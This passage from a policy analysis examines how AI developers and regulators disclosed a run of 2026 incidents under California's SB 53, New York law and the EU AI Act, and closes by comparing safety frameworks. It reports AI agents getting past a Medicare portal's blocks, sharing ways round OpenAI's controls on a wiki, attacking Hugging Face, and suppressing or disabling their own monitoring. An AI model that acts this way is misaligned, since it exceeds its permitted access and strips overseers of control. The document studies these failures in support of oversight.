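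Nolan found no American law that required disclosure, and the case for an EU requirement also looks weak. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, found that only the property part of the AI Act's definition of a serious incident was arguable, since nobody died and no infrastructure failed. He wrote that chatter on a dormant wiki is a long way from serious harm to property. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, noted that the Code's deadlines were not written for this kind of event. OpenAI did send the European Commission an incident report, although the Commission would not say when it arrived.

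### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the only one in the table where the public knows exactly when a developer told a public authority, because the authority was the victim.

An OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, it tried a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The portal repeatedly blocked it, but it found a way around the restrictions, read public and non-public files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that it had read patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

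The access happened on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament in November, says the message went to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff read it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. The prime minister's office heard after nine days, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September.

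OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). That explains the four weeks between the internal record and the email but doesn't justify them well. The email was five paragraphs long, and a short warning in August would have let the agency close the hole.

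OpenAI's silence in the two weeks after the email is easier to defend. Going public at once would have revealed a weakness that Services Australia had only begun to check on 14 September. The documents show that officials worried the company would announce the breach before the government was ready. In this case, the company's silence protected the victim and left the government to disclose the breach first.

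On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explained that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", under which OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. The six reports came from faster tracks. This rule makes sense while a weakness is unfixed, but it also means OpenAI will tend to publish first on incidents confined to its own systems and be slower on those an outsider might report first.

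Australia had no dedicated AI safety law at the time. Its government asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, and the case has strengthened its plans to legislate in 2027. The incident probably would not have been reportable under California's definition, because the agent got past a government website's blocks, not its developer's monitoring, and injured nobody.

### How long the public waited

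Hugging Face detected the intrusion while it was happening, and the public learned of it within days. In the three other cases with enough dates to compare, the public waited 98 days to learn of the Medicare incident, 103 for DseWiki and between 91 and 120 for Anthropic's earliest break-in.

These totals are similar, but the delays came at different stages. Anthropic took about three months to discover its problem and six days to publish it. OpenAI took at most 55 days to find the Medicare access and another 29 days to tell the agency, and the government took 14 more days to tell the public. On DseWiki, OpenAI seems to have found the agents after 28 days, and outsiders revealed them 75 days later.

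A legal deadline that runs from discovery would not have helped the victims of Anthropic's models, who needed someone to read the logs in April. If the Medicare access had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email, and a 72-hour deadline on 15 August. For DseWiki, a 15-day deadline starting on 21 June would have expired on 6 July, five days before other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. An official who knew that agents had been sharing ways round OpenAI's controls on a public website might have asked what else they were doing. However, no existing law clearly required a report about DseWiki, and the 6 July date assumes that whoever visited the site understood what they saw.

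Who reported first also depended more on how the misbehaviour came to light than on who the developer was. Victims went public first when they could see the harm in their own systems. When they could not, as at the companies Claude entered, the news depended on the developer checking its records and deciding to publish. In Google's case and DseWiki's, the developer confirmed the story only after others had told it. A company that can confirm a report within a day, as OpenAI did over the wiki, probably already had most of the facts.

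### What the count leaves out

The table includes only the nine incidents that became public. It omits any that a developer noticed, fixed and never mentioned, which are the ones outsiders are least likely to find. The developers' share of first reports, a third, is therefore probably too high. If developers had kept ten more incidents to themselves, their share would be three out of 19, or 16%. Ten is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many such incidents there were.

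Other incidents are public, but their source is unknown. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents that made close to 30 edits to a chemistry teacher's wiki, and agents that found exposed access keys and used them to pull public crime figures from an FBI site. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that a group of volunteers has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Much of this activity lacks independent confirmation, and no one has tied most of the sites to a company.

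The order of the categories is not reliable, because it depends on what counts as one incident. If each of the 12 further websites had its own row, outside researchers would have been first 13 times and would easily lead the table. Counting Anthropic's three break-ins separately would add two to the developers' total, and OpenAI's six reports of 16 September could add up to six more, depending on how much they overlap with incidents already listed. The finding that developers were often not first is more reliable, but it reflects OpenAI more than the industry, because five of the nine rows concern OpenAI, which was first to report one of them.

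Several of the rows also depend on each other. Hugging Face's disclosure led to OpenAI's on 21 July, which led Anthropic to search its logs. The same attack led OpenAI to the review that uncovered the Medicare access, and prompted the four researchers to look for the messages on DseWiki. At least four of the nine rows therefore trace back to one company noticing an intruder in July. If Hugging Face had missed it, the year's record might have been much shorter, even though the misbehaviour would have been just as common. After Anthropic's post, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler made the related point that two laboratories' disclosures within nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

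The dates cluster for the same reason. The datable events happened between April and July, and all the dated first reports appeared between 16 July and 5 October. Three months of heavy press attention are a poor guide to how developers behave when the press is paying less attention. Some companies may have published in August because silence looked riskier than usual, and others may have held back because of the attention OpenAI was getting.

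There is also no comparable year without the laws. California's law had been in force since January 2026, so every incident in the table became public while it applied. An earlier year would not be a fair comparison, even if someone counted its incidents in the same way, because the agents changed along with the law. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack the first known case of its kind, and the BBC reported that the Medicare access was believed to be the first breach of a government system by rogue AI agents. In 2025 developers had few events like these to disclose or conceal.

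## What have regulators been told that the public has not?

Regulators heard about some of the 2026 incidents before the public did, and they hold reports that the public may never see. Outsiders have figures for only one part of this unpublished record. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it alleged that the company had told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and had made 27 incidents public. The state has not proved its allegations, and the two figures may not count the same things.

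### What the secrecy rules cover

SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from California's Public Records Act, which lets anyone ask to see state records: reports of critical safety incidents, the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send to Cal OES, and reports from protected whistleblowers. In the copy of the law on CounselStack, a legal research site, the exemption covers every incident report submitted through the state's system, whether it comes from a developer such as OpenAI or a member of the public.

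The exemption lets officials refuse a request, but neither it nor anything else in that part of the law requires a developer to keep quiet. A company could file a report with Cal OES and post the same text on its website the same day.

The attorney general or Cal OES can pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or the appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, but they may still share the reports. The law contains no similar permission for internal-use summaries. Cal OES must limit access to those summaries to staff with a specific need to know, so only a handful of people may ever read them.

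Early news of misbehaviour inside a company is most likely to appear in internal-use summaries. On the default three-month schedule, a summary covering April to June 2026 would have been due around the time of the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI assessed the risk from its agents' message board in that period, Cal OES may have had a description of it weeks before the public did. Cal OES may have had nothing if OpenAI made no such assessment or chose another schedule.

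From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised yearly report. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it need not cover internal-use summaries or events that fall short of the legal definition. A Cal OES official told legislators in August that the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI incident of the year, did not meet the reporting threshold, so the first yearly report may omit it.

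Anonymity will also be hard to keep with so few companies involved. If Cal OES received two reports in a year from among half a dozen large developers, almost any detail about the model or the month would let readers guess who sent them. Officials who took the confidentiality rule seriously might publish little more than the number of reports.

New York's office will be able to withhold most of the same material. The state's Freedom of Information Law lets an agency refuse a request when disclosure would substantially injure a company's competitive position, endanger someone's life or safety, or weaken the security of computer systems, including those of an organisation that shared information with the agency. Most incident reports would fit at least one of these grounds. But the office can make rules about what a company discloses after a critical safety incident, so it could require a public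 notice alongside the private report.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, security interests and the conduct of investigations. Article 55 applies the same protection to everything that providers of models with systemic risk submit under it, including reports of serious incidents. Anyone may request documents from the Commission under a separate EU regulation on public access, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours release.

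Article 78 binds the people who apply the Act and leaves a provider free to publish its own information. All three regimes therefore let a developer tell the public what it has told the regulator. When a developer cannot do so, the reason is usually something else, such as a contract with a customer or a request from the police.

| Channel | What the authority receives | Who else may see it | What the public gets |
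|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports to Cal OES | Short reports from developers or members of the public | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies | Anonymised yearly information from 2027 |
| Internal-use summaries to Cal OES | Large developers' summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | Cal OES staff who need the information | Nothing scheduled |
| Whistleblower reports under SB 53 | Reports from protected employees | The same officials as for incident reports | No right to request them |
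| Reports to the EU's AI Office | Model Reports and serious-incident reports | National authorities where appropriate | Summaries of Model Reports in some cases |
| California attorney general's investigations | Answers to subpoenas, briefings | A court, if the state sues | Whatever the state includes in public filings or a trial brings out |

### Why a developer might tell only the regulator

The risk of lawsuits is the most obvious reason for a company to withhold information from the public. OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Two weeks later, a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to tell the company that it might have broken state and federal law "based on facts already in the public record", and asked it to preserve its documents. Some of those facts came from OpenAI's own statements.

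California's lawsuit against OpenAI also drew partly on the company's own disclosures, including incidents it had started to publish voluntarily, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A lawyer at another laboratory could reasonably conclude that any incident the laboratory publishes will be cited in a lawsuit. A confidential report carries less of this risk, but still some, because the attorney general enforces SB 53 and is also one of the officials the law allows to share incident reports.

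Security can justify keeping an incident from the public until the flaw is fixed, as it did while Services Australia was still checking its Medicare portal. This reason applies to only some incidents. An agent that deletes its own logs inside a company usually doesn't expose systems outside it, although a detailed account might help someone build a model that does the same.

A company may also fear that publishing incidents will hurt its reputation. A developer that publishes 27 incidents can look more dangerous than a rival that publishes two, even if the rival searched less thoroughly. Investors and customers cannot reliably tell whether a short list reflects safety or carelessness. A regulator that receives reports from several companies can at least compare them.

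Finally, once a developer has reported to the state, it has met its legal duty and faces no further deadline for deciding whether to publish. Anyone inside the company who wants to publish must then argue against its lawyers without a law that requires publication.

Developers still have strong reasons to publish. Victims or outside researchers may report an incident first, and a company that has stayed silent then has to explain both the incident and its silence, as OpenAI did over DseWiki. A regulator may also publish what it was told, as California did with the figure of 80. Publishing first lets the developer explain the context and gives other laboratories a reason to check their own systems.

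A company that reports honestly to regulators in private has to be more careful about reassuring the public, because the report is a dated record of what it knew. Suppose a company tells Cal OES in March that its agents have learned to avoid monitoring, then writes on its blog in April that it monitors them constantly. The attorney general could use the March report as evidence that the blog post was false. The company could still choose to say nothing in public.

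A company can report to both regulators and the public. While OpenAI was investigating the Hugging Face attack, its spokesperson Nate Evans promised that the company would send a technical report to the relevant government authorities and publish its findings, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. OpenAI published its account on 26 August, but the public can't compare it with what the authorities received.

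### What the European Commission knew

On 31 July the Commission said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed it before their incidents became public. This is the clearest evidence that a regulator knew first, but its lead was short. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and announced this on 21 July, so the Commission can have known of OpenAI's role only about a day before the public. Anthropic found the first signs of its three break-ins on 23 July and published on 30 July, so the Commission's lead was a week at most.

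In both cases, the companies told the Commission first and then the public. If confidential channels were replacing publication, these incidents would have stayed private for longer. But both companies were under unusual pressure after the Hugging Face attack.

In its statement, the Commission did not specify what "informed" meant. It could mean a telephone call to an official or a formal report of a serious incident, with a chain of events and a root cause. A company could make the call without accepting that the law required it. The Commission could not yet enforce the rules in July, so either company may have been acting voluntarily or preparing for the enforcement powers that took effect on 2 August.

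On 4 September, four outside researchers revealed the agents' messages on DseWiki. The Commission then confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not give the date, so it is unclear whether it knew before the public did. The site had received visits from addresses belonging to OpenAI on 21 June. If the report arrived in July, the Commission knew about the agents for two months while the wiki's users did not, and the case would be the best example so far of a developer disclosing a discovery only in confidence. If it arrived on 5 September, OpenAI reported to the regulator only after newspapers had carried the story.

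The date of the report contains no trade secret and no instructions for an attacker, and publishing it would have shown whether the reporting system worked. The Commission may have thought that a date would reveal the state of an inquiry, or that confirming one would lead journalists to ask for all the others, and Article 78 allows that view. But secrecy also protects OpenAI from embarrassment if the report was late, and the Commission if the report was early and officials did little with it.

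In August, the first month it could enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the Commission also sent its first requests for information, though accounts differ on the day. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and information about its model. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

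These requests could give the Commission information that developers would not have volunteered. A developer chooses which episodes to describe in its own incident report, but if the Commission asks for a list of every time agents reached the internet without permission, the developer must provide it or risk a fine. The same confidentiality rules cover the answers, so outsiders will probably learn what they contain only if the Commission takes formal action or a company publishes its reply.

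### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may have been in touch with OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack well before he announced an investigation. He had approved the company's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments and required an internal committee to review the safety of each model. In September he said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summarising a POLITICO report. If that is right, California had a source of information separate from SB 53 and Cal OES.

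California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. About seven weeks later, the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

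The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also cites the section of the Civil Code that lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Attorney General Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models, and that the testing itself endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users.

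SB 53, the state's disclosure law, is not among the laws cited there, and the news accounts list the same two claims. SB 53 could still come into the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. But the suit does not seek a penalty under SB 53, and a ruling for California would not by itself mean that OpenAI had broken that law.

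The older laws suit Bonta's purpose better in several ways. Cal OES had already told legislators that the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported, so it would be awkward for another state office to seek a penalty for failing to report it. SB 53's ban on false statements also excuses some false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, whatever the company believed.

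The remedies differ too. Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the $1 million maximum for a single breach of SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, for instance by the number of people a misleading statement reached.

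Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reported an allegation that OpenAI failed to put in place the continuous monitoring called for in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. If that policy is part of the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish and follow, the same facts could still support a claim under that law.

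OpenAI also published a finding that may fit SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident better than the Hugging Face attack does. In early October, the company reported that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An agent that defeats its developer's monitoring during ordinary work meets much of the definition's deception category. People could still dispute whether these agents used deceptive techniques and whether their behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Any report OpenAI sent to Cal OES about the finding would be confidential.

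### Where the figures of 27 and 80 come from

Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK pointed out in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) that the company had reported these cases itself and that they were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. No published account describes the state checking the number against OpenAI's logs.

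State officials have described the incidents in several ways. The complaint refers to "over 80" losses of control, the press release gives "at least 80", and Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". His office also used the phrase "cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). A loss of control is not necessarily a cyber incident, since an agent can ignore an instruction to stop and waste computing time without attacking anything.

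The smaller figure comes from IBTimes UK, which reported in its other account of the suit that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time California filed its complaint. That figure is probably the state's own count of the company's publications. NPR did not give it, but reported California's claim that OpenAI had admitted to more incidents than it had disclosed and more than outside researchers had found.

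If OpenAI and the state were counting the same kind of thing, the figures mean that OpenAI had published about a third of its known incidents and that at least 53 remained private. However, no published account of the suit defines either figure.

The number of private incidents could depend heavily on what counts as one incident. OpenAI's August report described at least five episodes, from the first attempted break-out in May to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could have counted those as five losses of control in its answer to the state. If it did, and the state counted the published report as one incident, then four of the 53 supposedly private incidents were already public. The same problem arises with DseWiki, where thousands of agents took part in what most people would call one incident.

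OpenAI may also have volunteered fewer than a third of the incidents, because the 27 may include some that outsiders discovered and the company merely confirmed. OpenAI admitted to "over" 80, so the true total might be 81 or considerably more.

The unpublished incidents could be minor. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. They could also include cases in which agents harmed other organisations, since OpenAI's reporting framework puts incidents that affect third parties on its slowest track. One-line descriptions of the incidents would settle much of this without exposing any security flaws, but neither OpenAI nor the state has published them.

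### What the state obtained, and what OpenAI replied

The attorney general's office may know little more than the total. It says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, The Vanguard USA reported. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company handed over only publicly available information, blog posts that the state called self-serving, and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described selected security incidents in general terms.

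Those communications may well be notices that OpenAI sent to organisations its agents had affected, since the company says it has notified them. If so, each recipient also knows more than the public, at least about its own case, and could have published what it knew. If a few dozen organisations received notices, some evidently chose not to publish, and victims have reasons not to tell customers about an intrusion.

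OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and would continue to share information. He also objected that the suit singled out one company for a problem all the major laboratories had found. He cited the technical report, the independent report, the notices to affected organisations, the stronger safeguards and the new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour.

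In the statements that Myrow, NPR and the Associated Press reported, OpenAI does not dispute the figure of 80 or explain why it had published only some of the incidents. Pusateri's comparison with other laboratories has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins and no one has publicly asked them for a total. The state disagrees with OpenAI about severity, citing the agent that entered the Australian health statistics portal in June.

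The complaint deserves the same caution as OpenAI's statements, since the state wrote it to win a case. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In August, OpenAI said its own internal alert led investigators to the link, and Hugging Face only helped confirm it. OpenAI's version would not excuse the warnings it missed in May and June, but it would suggest that its monitoring worked better than the complaint implies.

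The suit may eventually produce more information than the reporting laws have. Daniel Ho, a professor of technology law at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents, could yield a fuller account of what happened. A judge might also order OpenAI to monitor its agents better. But companies often ask courts to seal sensitive documents, and Myrow noted that a settlement before trial could keep the evidence from the public. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry, which could take years.

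Even if the figures of 27 and 80 prove comparable, they do not show that SB 53 moved discoveries into confidential channels. OpenAI gave the larger number to an attorney general who was investigating it under other powers, and the state then published the number. SB 53's own channel may have received reports of all the incidents or none. The figures do show that OpenAI knew of far more misbehaviour than anyone could have inferred from its published reports in July.

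### Whistleblowers and members of the public

Employees are the most likely to know about an incident that their company has not reported. SB 53 lets certain staff of a frontier developer report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on any investigation.

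The protection applies only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised this limit and reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. If 250 of a developer's 5,000 staff worked on such risks, the law would cover one in 20.

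The people who notice misbehaviour first are often employed to do something else. An engineer who maintains the software package service might see agents leaving each other notes there. An accountant might question a bill for unauthorised computing time. Neither is clearly responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who runs tests for a developer, as the staff of Irregular did for Anthropic, may not count as the developer's employee.

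Supporters of the narrow definition can point to other laws, but these protect the employees it leaves out only in some cases. California's general whistleblower statute covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a public authority. An engineer who told the police that the company's agents had broken into another firm's computers would probably qualify, because unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime. But an agent that switches off its monitoring inside the company may not break any law. An engineer outside the safety team who reported that to the attorney general would have to find some legal violation in it to be protected.

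The other two regimes rely on broader rules. New York's general whistleblower law protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who tell a public body about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers employees, former staff, contractors and job applicants. In some circumstances it also protects people who go public, such as when an authority has failed to act on a report. The AI Office has had an online tool for confidential tips since November 2025.

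SB 53 does not protect someone who goes straight to a journalist. Even so, four anonymous sources told Reuters about the dispute inside OpenAI over how widely to investigate the wiki incident. If they had gone to the attorney general instead, their reports would have been exempt from public-records requests, and the public might not have heard about the dispute until the state sued. An employee who wants protection must therefore accept that the report may stay secret.

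California's suit also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, NPR reported. If the company used rules or contracts to stop covered employees from reporting, it could have breached SB 53's whistleblower provisions. OpenAI has not been found liable for anything in the complaint.

To report an incident through the Cal OES portal, members of the public must know that a frontier model was involved and explain why the event meets the legal definition. The moderator of DseWiki could have done neither in June, when he thought he was deleting spam. The attorney general's office asked for less when it announced its subpoena. It invited anyone with information about the Hugging Face attack or "similar cybersecurity incidents or risks" to use its general complaint page, where a website owner could report strange traffic without knowing the cause.

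Other states are trying to reach the employees through the company. Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI for the names of everyone who raised a safety concern, The Next Web reported, in an inquiry that grew out of the attorneys general's August letter. With the names, investigators would know whom to question about the warnings that OpenAI missed. But the list would also identify people who may have spoken up believing only their managers would know, and employees at other laboratories could consider that the next time they see an agent misbehave.

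## Have published safety documents become fuller or more formulaic?

Since 2025 the largest AI developers have published more safety documents, with more commitments in them, but many of these commitments are looser than the ones they replaced. The loosening began before California's law applied and has continued at about the same rate, so the law probably explains little of it. Unlike the reports that companies send to Cal OES or the AI Office, these documents are public, so anyone can compare versions.

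### Signs of a formulaic document

It is easy to check whether a document covers every item the law lists, but a large developer could write a vague paragraph on each of SB 53's ten matters and leave readers no better able to predict what it will do. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* scored the statute, rather than any company, against ten principles of AI governance and rated it no better than "partial" on any of them. The analysis credited the law with a large volume of disclosure but concluded that it secures only a "disclosure of intentions". California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, according to Ziosi.

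A more useful test is whether anyone could show that a claim was false. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers rewrite their frameworks, gives an example. In December 2025 xAI said it would deploy a system only if the system was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. That is a low bar, but anyone able to run the test could check it. By June 2026 xAI had replaced it with a statement that it applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a "margin of security". The new statement uses the EU's legal term, "systemic risk", but is less informative, because no test result could prove that xAI had broken it.

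Repetition is harder to interpret, because it is desirable in some documents. A framework is a standing policy, so most of its text should stay the same from one version to the next. When Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety framework, from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, 56 of its 60 existing commitments were unchanged. A system card describes a single model, so if the same reassuring paragraph appeared in five cards in a row, readers could reasonably suspect that nobody had rewritten it for each model. Zhu's study left out system cards, so it cannot show whether they have become repetitive.

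Developers also publish findings that no law requires. If lawyers were reducing safety documents to the items required by statute, they would probably cut those findings first.

### What the frameworks contained before the laws applied

Safety frameworks became more common while they were still voluntary. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one, more than half of them during 2025. It also cited evidence that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights.

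Companies' safety frameworks were thin. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%, so companies could have promised much more by adopting commitments their competitors had already made.

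All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even about decisions as large as pausing development, so outsiders could not tell in advance what the company had committed to do.

Three of the researchers had helped to write the risk-management framework behind the criteria, so these scores partly reflect their own idea of good practice. The researchers also scored what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Still, the study is a useful baseline because it appeared in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 applied. Scoring the current frameworks on the same 65 criteria would be the simplest way to find out whether they have become fuller.

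By contrast, the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers far more than safety policies, found that developers' transparency had declined after an initial improvement, as Zhu notes.

### Twelve revisions compared

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and compared successive versions of seven of them, commitment by commitment. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what would follow. Changing "will" to "may" counted, but rewording a sentence without changing its force did not.

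Across twelve revisions, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments, and in 230 cases (75%) they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. They also added 173 new ones. Grouping Zhu's counts by the date of the newer version gives a rough before-and-after comparison:

| | Six revisions before 1 January 2026 | Six revisions after |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments in the older versions | 274 | 262 |
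| Not materially changed | 130 (47%) | 100 (38%) |
| Strengthened | 31 (11%) | 45 (17%) |
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 113 (41%) | 117 (45%) |
| New commitments | 52 | 121 |

The frameworks became fuller in 2026, when companies added 121 commitments, more than twice as many as in the earlier revisions. But Meta alone added 57 of them. The South Korean company Naver added another nine, though that count is too high because its earlier framework is public only as an English summary. The other four revisions added 55, slightly more than all six earlier revisions combined. Companies loosened their existing commitments at nearly the same rate in both periods.

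Zhu also checked whether a reader relying on a company's own announcement or changelog would have learned of each change. For 64% of material changes, the reader would not have. In about half of those cases the company had named the general area, such as a revised governance section, but not what had changed or in which direction. Companies failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. SB 53 requires a large developer to justify a material change but not to list every altered commitment. The share of unidentified changes was 60% before January 2026 and 67% afterwards, so the new duty did not coincide with any improvement.

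Zhu used versions of Claude for most of the classifying. Anthropic makes Claude, and its revisions account for more of the traced changes than any other company's. Zhu checked the disputed cases against the texts, but no second person coded the documents independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 items and classified 78% and 77% of them as weakenings, compared with 85% in Zhu's final codes for the same sample. Agreement was much lower on whether a company had announced a change. The finding that most changes were weakenings is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure, which depends on the announcement codes. The count also gives every commitment equal weight, so dropping a promise to stop training counts the same as holding a meeting less often.

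### Anthropic's documents, item by item

In May 2025 Anthropic's main safety document was version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It has since added a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53 and first published on 19 December 2025, and rewritten the policy as version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. It has also published a roadmap of its safety plans and a policy on reporting breaches of its own rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major developer to explain how it would follow SB 53.

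Anthropic says its compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage or loss of control by AI, with capability tiers for each. In March 2026 the company added early tiers for harmful manipulation, which is a named risk in the EU Code but is not part of California's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic calls these areas "systemic risk categories" in the changelog, so it seems to be using one document to satisfy both regimes.

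The law's influence is clearest in the section on updates. Zhu found that Anthropic's promise to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change follows the wording of SB 53 almost exactly. Anthropic also promises a changelog, which California doesn't require. But it has withdrawn the first three versions of the document from the site that hosts it, so readers can't check what Anthropic says it changed.

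The table compares version 2.2 of the policy with what replaced it. ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a stricter set of safeguards it applies to models that could be especially dangerous.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training of a model as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security until that security is in place | Delay as needed if Anthropic clearly leads its competitors, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
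| Deleting model weights | A commitment to delete them in certain security situations | None |
| When to assess a model fully | After a fourfold rise in effective computing power, or six months of improvement techniques | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Capabilities to watch | A list of those that may need stronger safeguards | No commitment to keep a list |
| Security audits | An expectation of independent validation, sampled audits and tests by expert outside attackers | Regular testing and independent review, in the compliance framework |
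| Showing changes | A marked-up copy of the revision | Marked-up copies of versions 3.1 to 3.4 but not 3.0; a changelog for the compliance framework |

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, it kept only nine of the 69 commitments in version 2.2 without material change. It weakened, removed or moved 56, strengthened four and added 26. It explained the rewrite in more than 14,000 words but did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes, even in general terms. One of the 27 was the removal of the list of capabilities to watch.

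Some rows of the table show improvements. A report on a fixed schedule could reveal a gradual build-up of risk that a fourfold trigger would miss. A Risk Report can also cover an internal model, about which SB 53 would give the public no information. Anthropic's documents now cover more subjects and arrive more often, but they contain fewer promises that an outsider could catch the company breaking.

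OpenAI's record is harder to compare, because the main version of its Preparedness Framework in Zhu's collection is still the one from April 2025. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, so like Anthropic it now has a second document beside the policy it wrote voluntarily.
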